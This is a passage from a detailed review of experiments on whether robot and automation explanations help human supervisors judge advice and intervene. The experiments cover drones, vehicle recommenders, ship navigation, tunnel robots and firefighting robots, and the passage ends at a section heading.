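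The group with adapted explanations also followed the robots' advice less often, 4.7 times on average compared with 6.2, although it reported more trust in the robots. (The medians in the thesis show the opposite, but the test statistic agrees with the averages, so the medians were probably swapped.) Following less advice is an improvement only if the rejected advice was worse than the accepted advice. A designer who chose explanations by their ratings could not have predicted this change in behaviour.

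### Rules for limiting explanations

These studies suggest four rules for when a robot should give a full explanation: when its confidence is low, when the event is critical to the mission, when the supervisor asks, or when she has time to read it. The choice of rule can greatly change which events the robot explains in full.

Suppose four drones do something unexpected within 20 seconds, near the end of a search. Drone A is following a tree stump that it has misclassified as a person. The table shows what the supervisor would see under three of the rules. It assumes that the confidence threshold is 70% and that the drones gave the same kinds of reasons earlier in the mission. If she had to ask for explanations, she would get none until she chose a drone to ask about.

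| Action | Drone's confidence | Explain if confidence is low | Explain if mission-critical | Explain less under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A follows a "person" | 94% | Brief notice | Full explanation | Brief notice |
| B flies lower in mist | 55% | Full explanation | Brief notice | Nothing |
| C goes around a no-fly zone | 99% | Brief notice | Brief notice | Nothing |
| D cannot land without help | 99% | Brief notice | Full explanation | Brief notice |

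A **low-confidence rule** directs the supervisor to the reports that the robot's software rates as most doubtful. It fails when a robot reports something false with high confidence, as drone A does. Suppose a fleet makes 100 reports in a day, 80 with 95% confidence and 20 with 60%. If those figures are accurate, about four of the confident reports and eight of the doubtful ones will be false. The supervisor gets explanations for the 20 doubtful reports, which cover about eight of the 12 errors. But if the confident reports are right only 85% of the time, about 12 errors will arrive without an explanation, and the display will look the same.

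This happened in the third DroneResponse video, where a drone reported non-existent mist with high confidence. The display therefore left out the detailed box, and only two of the seven experts noticed the error. The box might not have helped, because the experts were also unsure about the mist in the fourth video, which did show the box. A supervisor could instead check a random sample of confident reports during quiet periods. By checking 20 of the 80, she would find one error on average if the confidence figures were accurate, and three if they were not. She would not catch every mistake as it happened, but over several days she would learn how much to trust the figures.

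Confidence can also drop for many robots at once. If fog spreads across the search area, every drone's camera images get worse, and confidence may fall below the threshold for all of them. The supervisor would then get the most explanations when she was busiest.

**Mission-critical events.** Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving priority to actions that could jeopardise the mission. One of their experts similarly said that the weather alerts seemed unimportant and could be confusing. Under this rule, the supervisor in the example would get an explanation from drone A, because following a person is important whether or not the person is real. The researchers accept that she would not know about some other actions.

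The designer has to decide in advance which events are critical, but small events can add up. One drone slowing down for mist hardly matters. If every drone flies a quarter slower, a 60-minute search takes 80 minutes and may not finish before dark. A display that treated each slowdown as minor would never explain the delay. It would also need a fleet-wide rule, such as telling the supervisor when several drones change their behaviour for the same reason.

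Agrawal and Cleland-Huang would take both uncertainty and consequences into account. One simple way to do this is to rank explanations by the loss to expect if nobody checks the report:

priority = chance that the robot is wrong × cost if it is

If mistaking a tree stump for a person wastes 20 minutes, drone A's score is 6% × 20 = 1.2 minutes. If slowing down for non-existent mist wastes two minutes, drone B's score is 45% × 2 = 0.9 minutes. Drone A comes first, although its confidence is much higher. The ranking still depends on the reported confidence. If drone A reported 99% instead of 94%, its score would fall to 0.2 minutes and it would rank below drone B. Drone D needs a separate rule because it does need help, so the supervisor has to act on its message rather than check it.

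If robots explain their actions only on request, the supervisor gets no explanations she doesn't want. But she has to notice that something needs explaining, and Chiou and colleagues' pilot participants mostly did not ask, even with only one robot to watch. Asking also takes more effort. Chiou and colleagues count at least five steps, from working out what she needs to know to taking in the answer, compared with two when the information arrives unrequested. Explaining only on request works least well when a robot is confidently wrong, since a drone that seems to have found a person gives her no reason to ask. It works better for extra detail, provided a brief notice has already told her what happened.

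In Verhagen and colleagues' experiment, people who worked with an adaptive robot, which gave most reasons only once, scored almost as well on the freeze probe as those who got a reason every time. But the adaptive robot did not clearly reduce workload, so the experiment does not strongly support repeating fewer reasons. The benefit might be greater with a fleet, where there are more messages to remove.

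The robot measured time pressure by the clock, which is a poor guide to how busy a fleet supervisor is. She may have hours left in her shift but three drones that need attention now. Cutting messages when time is short can also remove a reason when a wrong decision would be hardest to correct. Giving each reason only once works only if the supervisor read it and it still applies. If drone B slows down for mist in the morning and because of a failing motor in the afternoon, she needs a new explanation. A colleague who takes over at midday also needs one, because he never saw the first.

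## Whether explanations improve judgement of a system's advice

Some fleet software also gives the supervisor advice, such as which drone should search a field or which robot should take over another's gauges, and waits for her answer. A good explanation should help her accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. Experimenters can test this fairly easily, because they decide in advance which recommendations are wrong and can count how many of the wrong ones people accept.

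### The accept-or-reject task

In the usual task, a system recommends a vehicle or a plan, and the participant accepts it or chooses an alternative. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments with one version, in which the participant sends one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. Each vehicle has scores for how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it will use, and lower scores are better. The screen shows how much each score matters to the mission. Storms, traffic and other conditions on a vehicle's route change its scores, and symbols on the map show by how much. A program called the Recommender does the arithmetic and recommends a vehicle, but it sometimes makes mistakes.

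In an invented mission, arrival time counts for 80% of the decision. A drone would take 20 minutes and a ground vehicle 24, but a storm on the drone's route adds 14 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. The Recommender misses the storm and proposes the drone. With a low-transparency display, the participant sees the proposal and which scores matter most, and has to work out the rest herself. With a high-transparency display, she also sees a bar chart of the Recommender's own figures. The drone's bar shows 20 minutes, with no storm symbol above it. If she compares the bar with the map, she can see that the Recommender missed the storm.

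### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

An explanation can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at rejecting wrong advice. Suppose 75 of a system's 100 recommendations are right. Without an explanation, people accept 90% of the right ones and reject 40% of the wrong ones, so 77.5% of their decisions are correct. With an explanation, they accept 95% of the right ones but reject only 30% of the wrong ones, and their accuracy rises to 78.75%.

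| Average number | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 75) | 67.5 | 71.25 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 25) | 10 | 7.5 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 77.5 | 78.75 |

Accuracy rises from 77.5% to 78.75%, although people catch fewer errors. Someone who accepted all the system's advice would score 75% and catch none. In this example, the explanation mainly makes people more willing to agree with the system.

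Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often the system is right. The explanation prevents 3.75 needless rejections and causes 2.5 more wrong acceptances, so it does more harm than good if a wrong acceptance is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a needless rejection. With these rates of acceptance and rejection, the explanation raises accuracy only if more than two-thirds of the recommendations are right. If 60% are right, accuracy falls from 70% to 69%.

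Many researchers also report sensitivity, or d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. In the example, sensitivity rises from 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 to 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12. So sensitivity can also improve while people catch fewer errors. Researchers have to report correct rejections separately to find out whether an explanation helps a supervisor catch a system's mistakes.

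### Seventeen experiments up to January 2021

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers the early research. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments published between January 2000 and 5 January 2021, and got 1,714 results, including 139 duplicates. They kept 59 papers after screening titles and abstracts, and 17 after reading the full texts. In six of the experiments, participants responded to a system's proposals. In five, they supervised automation and stepped in when necessary, and in the other six they only watched.

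The experiments with proposals gave the most encouraging results. In three of them, greater transparency helped people use right proposals and reject wrong ones, while a fourth found no effect. None of the six found a change in workload. People answered faster in two experiments, more slowly in one and at the same speed in another.

Mercado et al. (2016) and Stowers et al. (2020) ran the best-known early experiments of this kind. Participants defended a military base with air, land and sea vehicles. An agent proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and the participant had to choose the best one. In Mercado et al.'s experiment, people accepted more right plans and rejected more wrong ones when the display showed more information. Stowers et al. also found more correct responses. These results gave reason to hope that explanations would help people catch errors.

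Transparency also tended to help in the experiments where people supervised automation, although people detected fewer problems in one and had a higher workload in another. The experiments in which people only watched provide little evidence about judgement, because participants had nothing to accept or reject. Three of them used the US Army's simulated supply-carrying robot. In one, a fuller display helped people understand the situation and anticipate what would happen. In another, adding the underlying factors behind each item on the display made no difference to situation awareness, perhaps because the simpler display already showed the main influence on the robot's reasoning.

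Van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate an average effect because some papers reported few or no statistics. They instead describe how many results went in each direction, which gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 experiments used participants with no expertise in the job. Only five measured situation awareness, workload and performance together. The search also ended before the Western Australian experiments described below, whose results on correct rejection were less hopeful.

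### When the system is often or rarely wrong

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a fuller explanation helps people adjust to a system's error rate. Its 193 participants, mostly students, each completed 120 missions in one of four groups. The automated adviser, called the Recommender, was reliable on 65% of missions for half the participants and on 90% for the rest. One display showed only the Recommender's final score for each vehicle. The other also showed how the Recommender had calculated that score, including which storms and other conditions it had taken into account.

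Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The researchers counted a correct acceptance only if both answers were right, so a participant could not score by blindly accepting a plan based on faulty figures.

The fuller display raised correct acceptances from 88% to 94%, a medium-to-large effect (partial eta squared 0.13). With the simpler display, people working with the less reliable system accepted less of its good advice than people working with the more reliable one, and the effect was large (d = 1.06). With the fuller display, this gap was no longer statistically significant. Seeing the calculation seems to have let people judge each recommendation separately, instead of distrusting all of them because the system was often wrong.

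The fuller display did not significantly change how often people correctly rejected wrong plans. Among people with the fuller display, those using the less reliable system rejected 76% of wrong plans and those using the more reliable system rejected 65%. People with the simpler display and the more reliable system rejected 67%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the explanation less carefully when the system was usually right.

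That account is plausible but weakly supported. The researchers did not record where people looked, so they could not tell whether participants skipped the explanation or read it and misunderstood it. The overall test of whether the display changed the effect of reliability on correct rejections was not significant, and the comparison of 76% with 65% appears to use a one-sided test. Participants with the more reliable system saw at most 12 wrong plans, so two or three decisions could change a person's score considerably.

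People took 13.5 seconds on average to make a correct decision with the fuller display, instead of 18.0, and rated their workload slightly lower. Faster decisions help someone who has other robots to look after, but people may have been faster either because they checked more efficiently or because they checked less.

### Explanations and confidence ratings

A system can also show a confidence rating with its advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 undergraduates advice from a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. Everyone completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. About half also saw a confidence rating for each recommendation, either "highly" or "somewhat" confident.

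The table shows the results for the 64 people who did not see confidence ratings. The overall accuracy figures are calculated from the acceptance and rejection rates.

| Average result | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Correct decisions overall | 82% | 87% |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
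| Workload (maximum 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust (maximum 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

High transparency improved accuracy, almost entirely because people accepted more correct recommendations. Over 100 missions, they accepted about 4.5 more correct recommendations, a fairly large effect (d = 0.70), and rejected only about 0.25 more wrong ones, which was not a significant change. The effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, was smaller (d = 0.39). People also became more inclined to agree with the system.

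A small improvement in correct rejections could have gone unnoticed. Each person's rate came from only 25 wrong recommendations per display, and these rates varied much more between people than the rates of correct acceptance did. Participants did have room to improve, since they accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations with either display.

Advice marked "highly confident" was right 90% of the time and advice marked "somewhat confident" was right 60% of the time. The researchers explained these figures during training, yet people who saw these confidence ratings did no better overall than people who did not.

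Participants did use the system's confidence ratings. When the system was highly confident, they accepted 91% of right advice and rejected 64% of wrong advice. When it was only somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of right advice and rejected 74% of wrong advice. They caught more errors at the lower confidence level but also rejected more good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. High transparency did not prevent this trade-off.

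Checking was much more useful for the doubtful recommendations. Participants made about 82% of these decisions correctly, compared with the 60% they would have got right by accepting every recommendation. For the high-confidence recommendations, they got about 88% right, slightly below the 90% from always accepting. This supports directing a supervisor's attention to doubtful advice, provided the confidence ratings are accurate and all mistakes are equally serious.

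Confidence information worked better in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, described by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which pilots got advice about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But the system's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing that. This would not have worked for the students, because the low-confidence advice they received was right 60% of the time.

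### Explanations with and without a recommendation

Some researchers suspect that people have less reason to study the analysis once they have a recommendation, so it might be better to show them only the analysis and let them decide. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students. One group saw no analysis, another saw the system's final scores, and a third saw both the scores and how the system had calculated them. Every student completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without.

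People chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. Accepting every recommendation would have been less accurate, so people must have caught some of the errors. Showing the analysis improved accuracy when people also had a recommendation (d = 0.50), but did not improve it significantly when they had no recommendation.

Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the analysis helped only alongside a recommendation. The results don't establish this, because the analysis's effects with and without a recommendation did not differ significantly. They are, however, evidence against the prediction that the analysis would be more useful without a recommendation.

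Recommendations may have made people less careful. Participants also judged whether the system's figures were accurate, and they were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. It might be larger in a real control room, where nobody asks the supervisor after every decision whether the figures were accurate.

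The experiment also helps to explain why fuller displays seem to save time. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds on average with no analysis, 19.9 seconds with the final scores and 15.7 seconds with the full calculation, and workload followed the same pattern. The full calculation was much quicker to use than the final scores alone, as in the 2023 experiment, but it was no quicker than having no analysis. This gives designers little reason to expect that adding an explanation to a display that has none will save the supervisor time.

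### Letting people choose how much they see

Another idea is to show the full explanation only to people who want it, on the assumption that people who ask for it will read it properly. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this idea, with 73 and 88 students. The advice was right 80% of the time. Each person used a low-transparency display, a high-transparency display and one that let them choose.

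Participants chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it did not slow them down and added little clutter. In the second experiment, 21 people never chose it and 12 always did. Participants in the first experiment tended to choose it for missions they had rated as harder, which suggests they had some idea of when they needed help.

However, people did not choose the fuller display significantly more often when more was at stake. In the first experiment, some missions carried a bigger financial penalty for a wrong choice. People asked for the fuller display on 40% of these missions and 37% of the others. A supervisor who asks for explanations only when a decision looks difficult could miss an error in a decision that looks easy but has serious consequences.

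Being able to choose did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate in either experiment. High transparency had less effect than in the earlier work. It increased correct acceptances but did not significantly improve correct rejections or sensitivity over the whole session. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that mixing the two fixed displays in the first experiment made it harder for people to learn to use the fuller one.

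The second experiment kept the displays in separate blocks of missions, and its results suggest that people need practice to benefit from high transparency. It made no significant difference in the first block, but by the last block people using the high-transparency display were better at telling right advice from wrong (d = 0.60). The groups were fairly small, but the results are a reason not to judge an explanation by how people use it at first.

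The researchers then pooled six of their laboratory's experiments comparing low and high transparency. On average, high transparency increased correct acceptances, sensitivity, trust and ratings of usability. People also decided faster and reported less workload. They did not reject significantly more wrong advice, and were more inclined to agree with the system.

The pooled result is the strongest evidence here because it includes the two disappointing experiments and does not depend on any one sample. However, all six experiments came from one laboratory and used the same or a very similar task. The result might differ in another laboratory, or even with another chart.

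### Why correct rejections did not improve

The pattern may arise because confirming a right answer is easier than finding a mistake. When the Recommender is right, the participant can quickly follow the calculation in its chart and see that it agrees with the map. When the Recommender has missed a storm, she has to notice that a symbol is missing from a chart that otherwise looks convincing and may even have the wrong vehicle's bar outlined in green. The chart can therefore make good advice much easier to accept while giving participants little help in rejecting bad advice.

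The Western Australian researchers put more weight on how people direct their attention. If a system is usually right, checking its work rarely changes the decision, so people check less. This can be sensible. A person supervising ten robots might accept a recommendation about which one to charge first and save her attention for decisions that could damage a robot.

Both explanations could be true, and they have different remedies. If people look at the chart but don't notice what is missing, the display should make omissions easier to see. If they don't look, a clearer chart will not help much, and the supervisor may need a reason to check, such as a warning that a mistake would have serious consequences. The researchers propose recording participants' eye movements, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

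A display cannot list everything the system overlooked if it relies only on the system's own data. If the Recommender's software had data on the missing storm, it would have included it. Revealing the omission requires a separate source, such as a weather feed that flags every storm on the route, whether or not the planner took it into account.

### Experienced ship navigators

Students may use explanations differently from people who do the job. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 nautical navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment was the last stage of a project described in the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. Earlier stages included observations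 and interviews with 11 navigators to find out what a supervisor needs to know, and workshops with five navigators to develop the display.

Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their workload. Unlike the confidence experiment, this one used people with relevant expertise and measured situation awareness. However, the navigators' task was to interpret what the system showed them, which is different from refusing a bad manoeuvre, so the result is better evidence about understanding than about judging advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite the study as a reason to be careful about adding transparency when people must decide quickly, including in navigation.

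### Why the results differ

Researchers use "transparency" to describe different additions to a screen. The Western Australian team added a chart of the system's calculations and treated confidence ratings separately. In the second experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the transparency condition added a confidence rating to advice about avoiding ship collisions. The 56 undergraduates got advice that was right on 24 of the 32 occasions when they needed to manoeuvre. Someone can learn from a confidence rating that a recommendation is doubtful, but not which part of the calculation to check.

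The purpose of an explanation may also matter. Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that descriptive explanations had a more positive impact on participants than prescriptive ones. A description of the storm on a drone's route gives the supervisor something to check against the map, while an instruction to send the ground vehicle does not.

An explanation is also more likely to appear helpful when it replaces a confusing display than when it is added to a clear one, as the decision times in the 2025 experiment illustrate. Format can matter as much as content. Gegoff and colleagues think people used their fuller chart quickly because it relied on bars and symbols, whereas some earlier experiments used text or complicated graphics.

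The choice of measure can change the conclusion even within one experiment. In one study in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, transparency improved situation awareness when researchers tested it with a freeze probe, but not when participants rated their own awareness. Similarly, researchers who report only total correct decisions may count greater agreement with a mostly reliable system as better judgement.

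These differences don't explain all of the disagreement. Mercado et al. found that people correctly rejected wrong advice more often with greater transparency, while the pooled Western Australian experiments showed no improvement. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara et al. in which people with more transparency rejected fewer wrong recommendations and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. All three teams gave people advice about uncrewed vehicles, so the type of task can't explain the disagreement. The details of the displays and of the system's errors seem more likely causes, but nobody has varied them systematically enough to say which matter.

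### What choosing between two vehicles leaves untested

In the Western Australian task, one of the two vehicles is always right, so a student who finds an error in the recommendation can simply choose the other vehicle. A fleet supervisor who rejects a plan may have to make a better one herself, and a better one may not exist. She might therefore accept a plan she doubts, or spend so long looking for an alternative that it comes too late to help.

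The student also knows when to decide. Nothing else needs her attention, and the mission does not change while she thinks. She finds out immediately whether she was right, so she can learn how often the Recommender fails and what its mistakes look like. A supervisor may not learn for hours, or ever, that a drone took a poor route. Transparency also does not seem to make up for having too much to do. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report that in their laboratory's earlier experiments it did not offset the harm that a second task or severe time pressure did to people's use of advice.

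Wrong advice was also common enough in these experiments for researchers to measure how people responded to it, and participants knew to expect some. If a planner were wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, a supervisor might go for weeks without seeing a mistake. Participants correctly rejected wrong advice less often when the system was more reliable. This difference is uncertain, but it suggests that the supervisor would be less likely than the students to catch a mistake.

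Most importantly, participants always had the evidence on screen to catch the Recommender's mistake, because the map showed the storm even when the chart did not. In the DroneResponse videos, drones reported a person or mist that was not there. Those errors were harder to catch because the supervisor's main evidence was the same unclear picture that the software had misread. The equivalent in the vehicle task would be a storm missing from both the chart and the map. The explanation would then match everything on the screen, and even a participant who checked every figure would accept the wrong vehicle.

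## Whether explanations help supervisors intervene

When a robot gets stuck, a supervisor has to find the problem, work out what to do, and act before the delay causes harm. The accept-or-reject experiments leave out most of this work.

### The steps of an intervention

Suppose hospital robot 4 stops in a corridor at 14:00, carrying a blood sample that the laboratory needs by 14:10. The supervisor has to:

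1. notice that the robot has stopped
2. diagnose the cause, such as a parked bed or a dirty sensor
3. decide whether the robot will recover alone
4. choose a remedy, such as a different route or a call to the ward
5. act while the remedy can still work.

An explanation helps a supervisor notice a problem only if it appears without her asking, and then it also works as an alert. This makes experiments hard to interpret. If she reacts quickly to a pop-up that reads "Robot 4 has stopped because a bed is blocking the corridor", she might have reacted just as quickly to "Robot 4 has stopped".

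Knowing why a robot has stopped is more useful to a supervisor once she is looking at that robot. She should wait if a person is standing in the corridor, since they will probably move within seconds, but act if the obstacle is a parked bed, which may stay there all afternoon. An alert that shows only "stopped" looks the same in both cases. Knowing the cause also rules out some remedies, since a new route won't help a robot with a broken wheel.

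But explanations take time to read. If the supervisor would need 40 seconds to diagnose the problem from the map and camera, but only ten after spending eight seconds reading an explanation, she saves 22 seconds. If she could have recognised the bed on camera in five seconds, reading the explanation instead makes her three seconds slower.

### When novices and experts step in

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide to intervene when they receive no explanations. Twenty-seven people each supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics or AI but were new to the simulator, and five were experienced.

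The researchers built a failure into each mission, such as a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. Participants could intervene once per mission by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The mission then stopped, and the researchers ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot went on to explore.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants. Novices mostly reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, sitting close to a wall or returning to areas it had already explored. Experienced participants gave the robot more time and stepped in when it was exploring inefficiently. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time.

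Experienced participants pointed the robot away from the trouble spot, while novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way and, in one mission, sent it into a narrow tunnel. Robots explored significantly more with help from experienced or intermediate participants than the robot did alone, but not with help from novices. Even so, the novices who rated their confidence gave themselves 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for intermediates.

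In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this mistake, although the display showed the robot's planned path. Supervisors have little reason to look closely at a robot that is moving steadily, even if it is going the wrong way.

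The differences between the groups are less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The analysis seems to treat each person's four missions as independent and to compare them with a single run of the robot alone in each tunnel. Allowing only one intervention may also have encouraged people to wait, because anyone who intervened early could not do so again if a worse problem came up later.

The novices noticed problems soon enough, but they struggled to judge whether the robot would recover and where to send it. A louder alert would not have helped with either judgment. A message such as "path blocked, trying a second way round" might have helped them decide whether to wait, but the researchers did not test explanations.

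### Teaching a robot when to ask for help

Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. Many robots use a fixed rule to decide when to ask, such as sending an alert after standing still for a certain time. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) instead trained software to make that decision.

The software repeatedly chooses between carrying on and asking for help. It looks at the robot's recent speed, movement and exploration, the time since the last alert, and maps of nearby obstacles. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that earn a high score. It learned from records of 134 simulated missions, with the following scores:

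- **Exploring:** +1 if the explored area has just grown, and −1 if it has not.
- **Asking and getting help:** between about 6 and 11 if the explored area then grows, and −1 if it does not.
- **Asking and getting no help:** +1 if the robot stays stuck, because the request was justified, and −1 if it makes progress anyway.

The score for a successful request depends on how much the explored area grows:

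score = 1 + 10 ÷ (1 + e^(−growth in area))

Growth of 0.1 square metres scores about 6.2, and growth of three square metres scores about 10.5. The software therefore receives most of the available score for any measurable progress after an intervention, even if the robot would have made that progress without it.

The researchers partly checked for this problem by replaying 40 situations from their simulations, each with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with the intervention, so the interventions were useful on average. But the simulated supervisors always responded immediately, which real ones do not.

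During training, the software also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help. It mostly requested help when it predicted little progress alone, and in those situations it did so more often when it predicted that help would be useful. This avoids pointless interruptions, but a robot may also not request help because the software predicts that the supervisor can't provide it. In a fleet, the supervisor could easily take the lack of a request as a sign that the robot is fine.

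Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors. Each completed three ten-minute missions: one without alerts, one with fixed-rule alerts and one with learned alerts. The fixed rule sent an alert if the robot moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. Throughout, participants also had to check photographs of objects that the robot had detected.

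| Average result | No alerts | Fixed-rule alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (maximum 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more than with fixed-rule alerts and 19% more than with no alerts, and both differences were statistically significant. Fixed-rule alerts raised average exploration by only 5% over no alerts, so most of the improvement came from better timing. Workload was also significantly lower with learned alerts than in either other condition.

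The learned policy mainly reduced the number of fruitless alerts, from about nine per mission with the fixed rule to about four, estimated by multiplying the averages. The comparison slightly favours the learned policy because an intervention counted as a success only if it produced progress before the next alert, and fixed-rule alerts came closer together. Recovery time did not differ significantly, so there is no clear evidence that people responded faster or chose better remedies.

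These gains came from deciding when to alert people, without telling them why. The fixed-rule alerts used a generic message, and the learned policy outputs only whether to ask. Researchers who add well-timed explanations to a display without alerts could find similar gains and wrongly attribute them to the content of the explanations rather than their timing. However, more than a third of the learned alerts did not lead to a useful intervention, and some of those might have if the supervisor had known what was wrong.

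### Explaining a failure to the person who has to fix it

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested whether explaining why a robot failed helps people choose the right remedy. They simulated a robot that had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each attempt failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being missing, hidden behind something, out of reach or too close to other objects. Each type of failure had one correct remedy.

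Seventy crowd workers first diagnosed six failures without explanations and chose a remedy for each. They then did the same for 12 more failures, in one of five groups:

- **No explanation.**
- **Failed action:** the robot could not find the object.
- **Failed action and cause:** it could not find the object because the object was hidden from view.
- **Failed action and history:** it had finished scanning the objects around it but could not find the right one.
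- **All three:** the failed action, its cause and the history.

The researchers measured how much each person's F1 score improved between the two rounds. For each category, this score combines the share of the person's answers that were right with the share of true cases they found.

People who were told the cause of a failure improved significantly more at diagnosing failures than people who got no explanation or were told only which action had failed. They also improved more at choosing remedies than people who got no explanation, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage there over people told only which action had failed. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier paper on the same kind of task, did report that advantage, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

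When an explanation states the cause of a failure, such as an object being hidden from view, people can diagnose the failure by repeating what they read, so better diagnosis is not surprising. Choosing a remedy is a better test because it requires another step, and explanations improved those choices less consistently. The fullest explanation led to significantly better remedies than no explanation for failures in the robot's hardware or software, which people could not see in the pictures, but no type of explanation had a statistically significant advantage for failures visible in the scene.

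Supervisors may therefore gain most from an explanation when the camera can't show them the problem. This fits Chiou and colleagues' collapsed-building experiment, where explanations made little difference to people who could often see the obstacle themselves.

Das and colleagues also trained a model to write the explanations. The model gave the right explanation 82% of the time on average in a simulated office it had not seen in training. It sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one too close to others, which could lead someone to move the wrong thing.

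In a second experiment, with 41 people, those who read the model's explanations diagnosed failures significantly better than those who read none. Their advantage in choosing remedies narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). They did not differ significantly from people who read handwritten explanations, so the researchers concluded that the model's explanations were as effective. But with 12 to 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers had also trained ten versions of the model and picked the one that did best on the same office scenes they later showed participants.

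Participants in both experiments chose a remedy but did not carry it out. They looked at animated snapshots of one robot that had already failed, so they did not have to notice the problem or decide whether to wait. The researchers also excluded people who diagnosed every failure correctly in the first round, which made sense for a study of novices but removed the people who most resembled experienced supervisors.

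### Taking decisions back from a firefighting robot

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes a study in which 72 people each supervised two simulated firefighting robots, one at a time, as the robots searched a burning building. Some decisions put lives at risk, such as whether to send in firefighters to rescue an injured person. If the robot rated a decision's moral sensitivity as low enough, it made the decision itself. Otherwise, it handed the decision to the supervisor. During the mission, the supervisor could take over a decision the robot had kept or give back one it had handed over.

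The robot calculated moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas based on a survey of 54 people. For a rescue in a building that was hotter than the safety limit, with the victim far from the source of the fire, the formula was:

moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse

With 50 minutes left, the decision is rated 3.97. One robot handed decisions rated above 3.5 to the supervisor, so it would hand over this one. The other's threshold was 5.0, so it would decide for itself unless the supervisor took over.

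All participants saw the situation, the options, the moral sensitivity rating and who would decide. One group saw nothing more. Another also saw a chart of how much each factor had contributed to the rating. The last group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written in advance.

People who saw the list of possible consequences overrode the robot significantly more often than either of the other groups, mainly by taking decisions for themselves. The chart, which gave the reason for the robot's choice, made no clear difference. Only the chart was an explanation in the strict sense, so the result gives little support to the idea that explanations lead people to intervene.

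More overrides help only if people override the right decisions. With the more autonomous robot, people who saw the consequences took over more often as moral sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the other groups showed no such trend. This result is encouraging, but it comes from an exploratory chart with an average of 25 decisions at each point.

The researchers treated 4.2 as the point at which a person should decide, because their survey respondents became uncomfortable with a robot deciding at that point. A takeover above 4.2 therefore matched the respondents' views but did not necessarily correct a bad decision. The explanations had no significant effect on how many victims the teams rescued, but most teams rescued everyone, so there was little room for improvement.

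*Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots* (Negrilă, 2024), a related bachelor's thesis from Delft, compared explanations shown on request with explanations that were always visible. It found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction among 40 participants. Neither measure shows whether people intervened when they should have.

### Explaining why a command will not work

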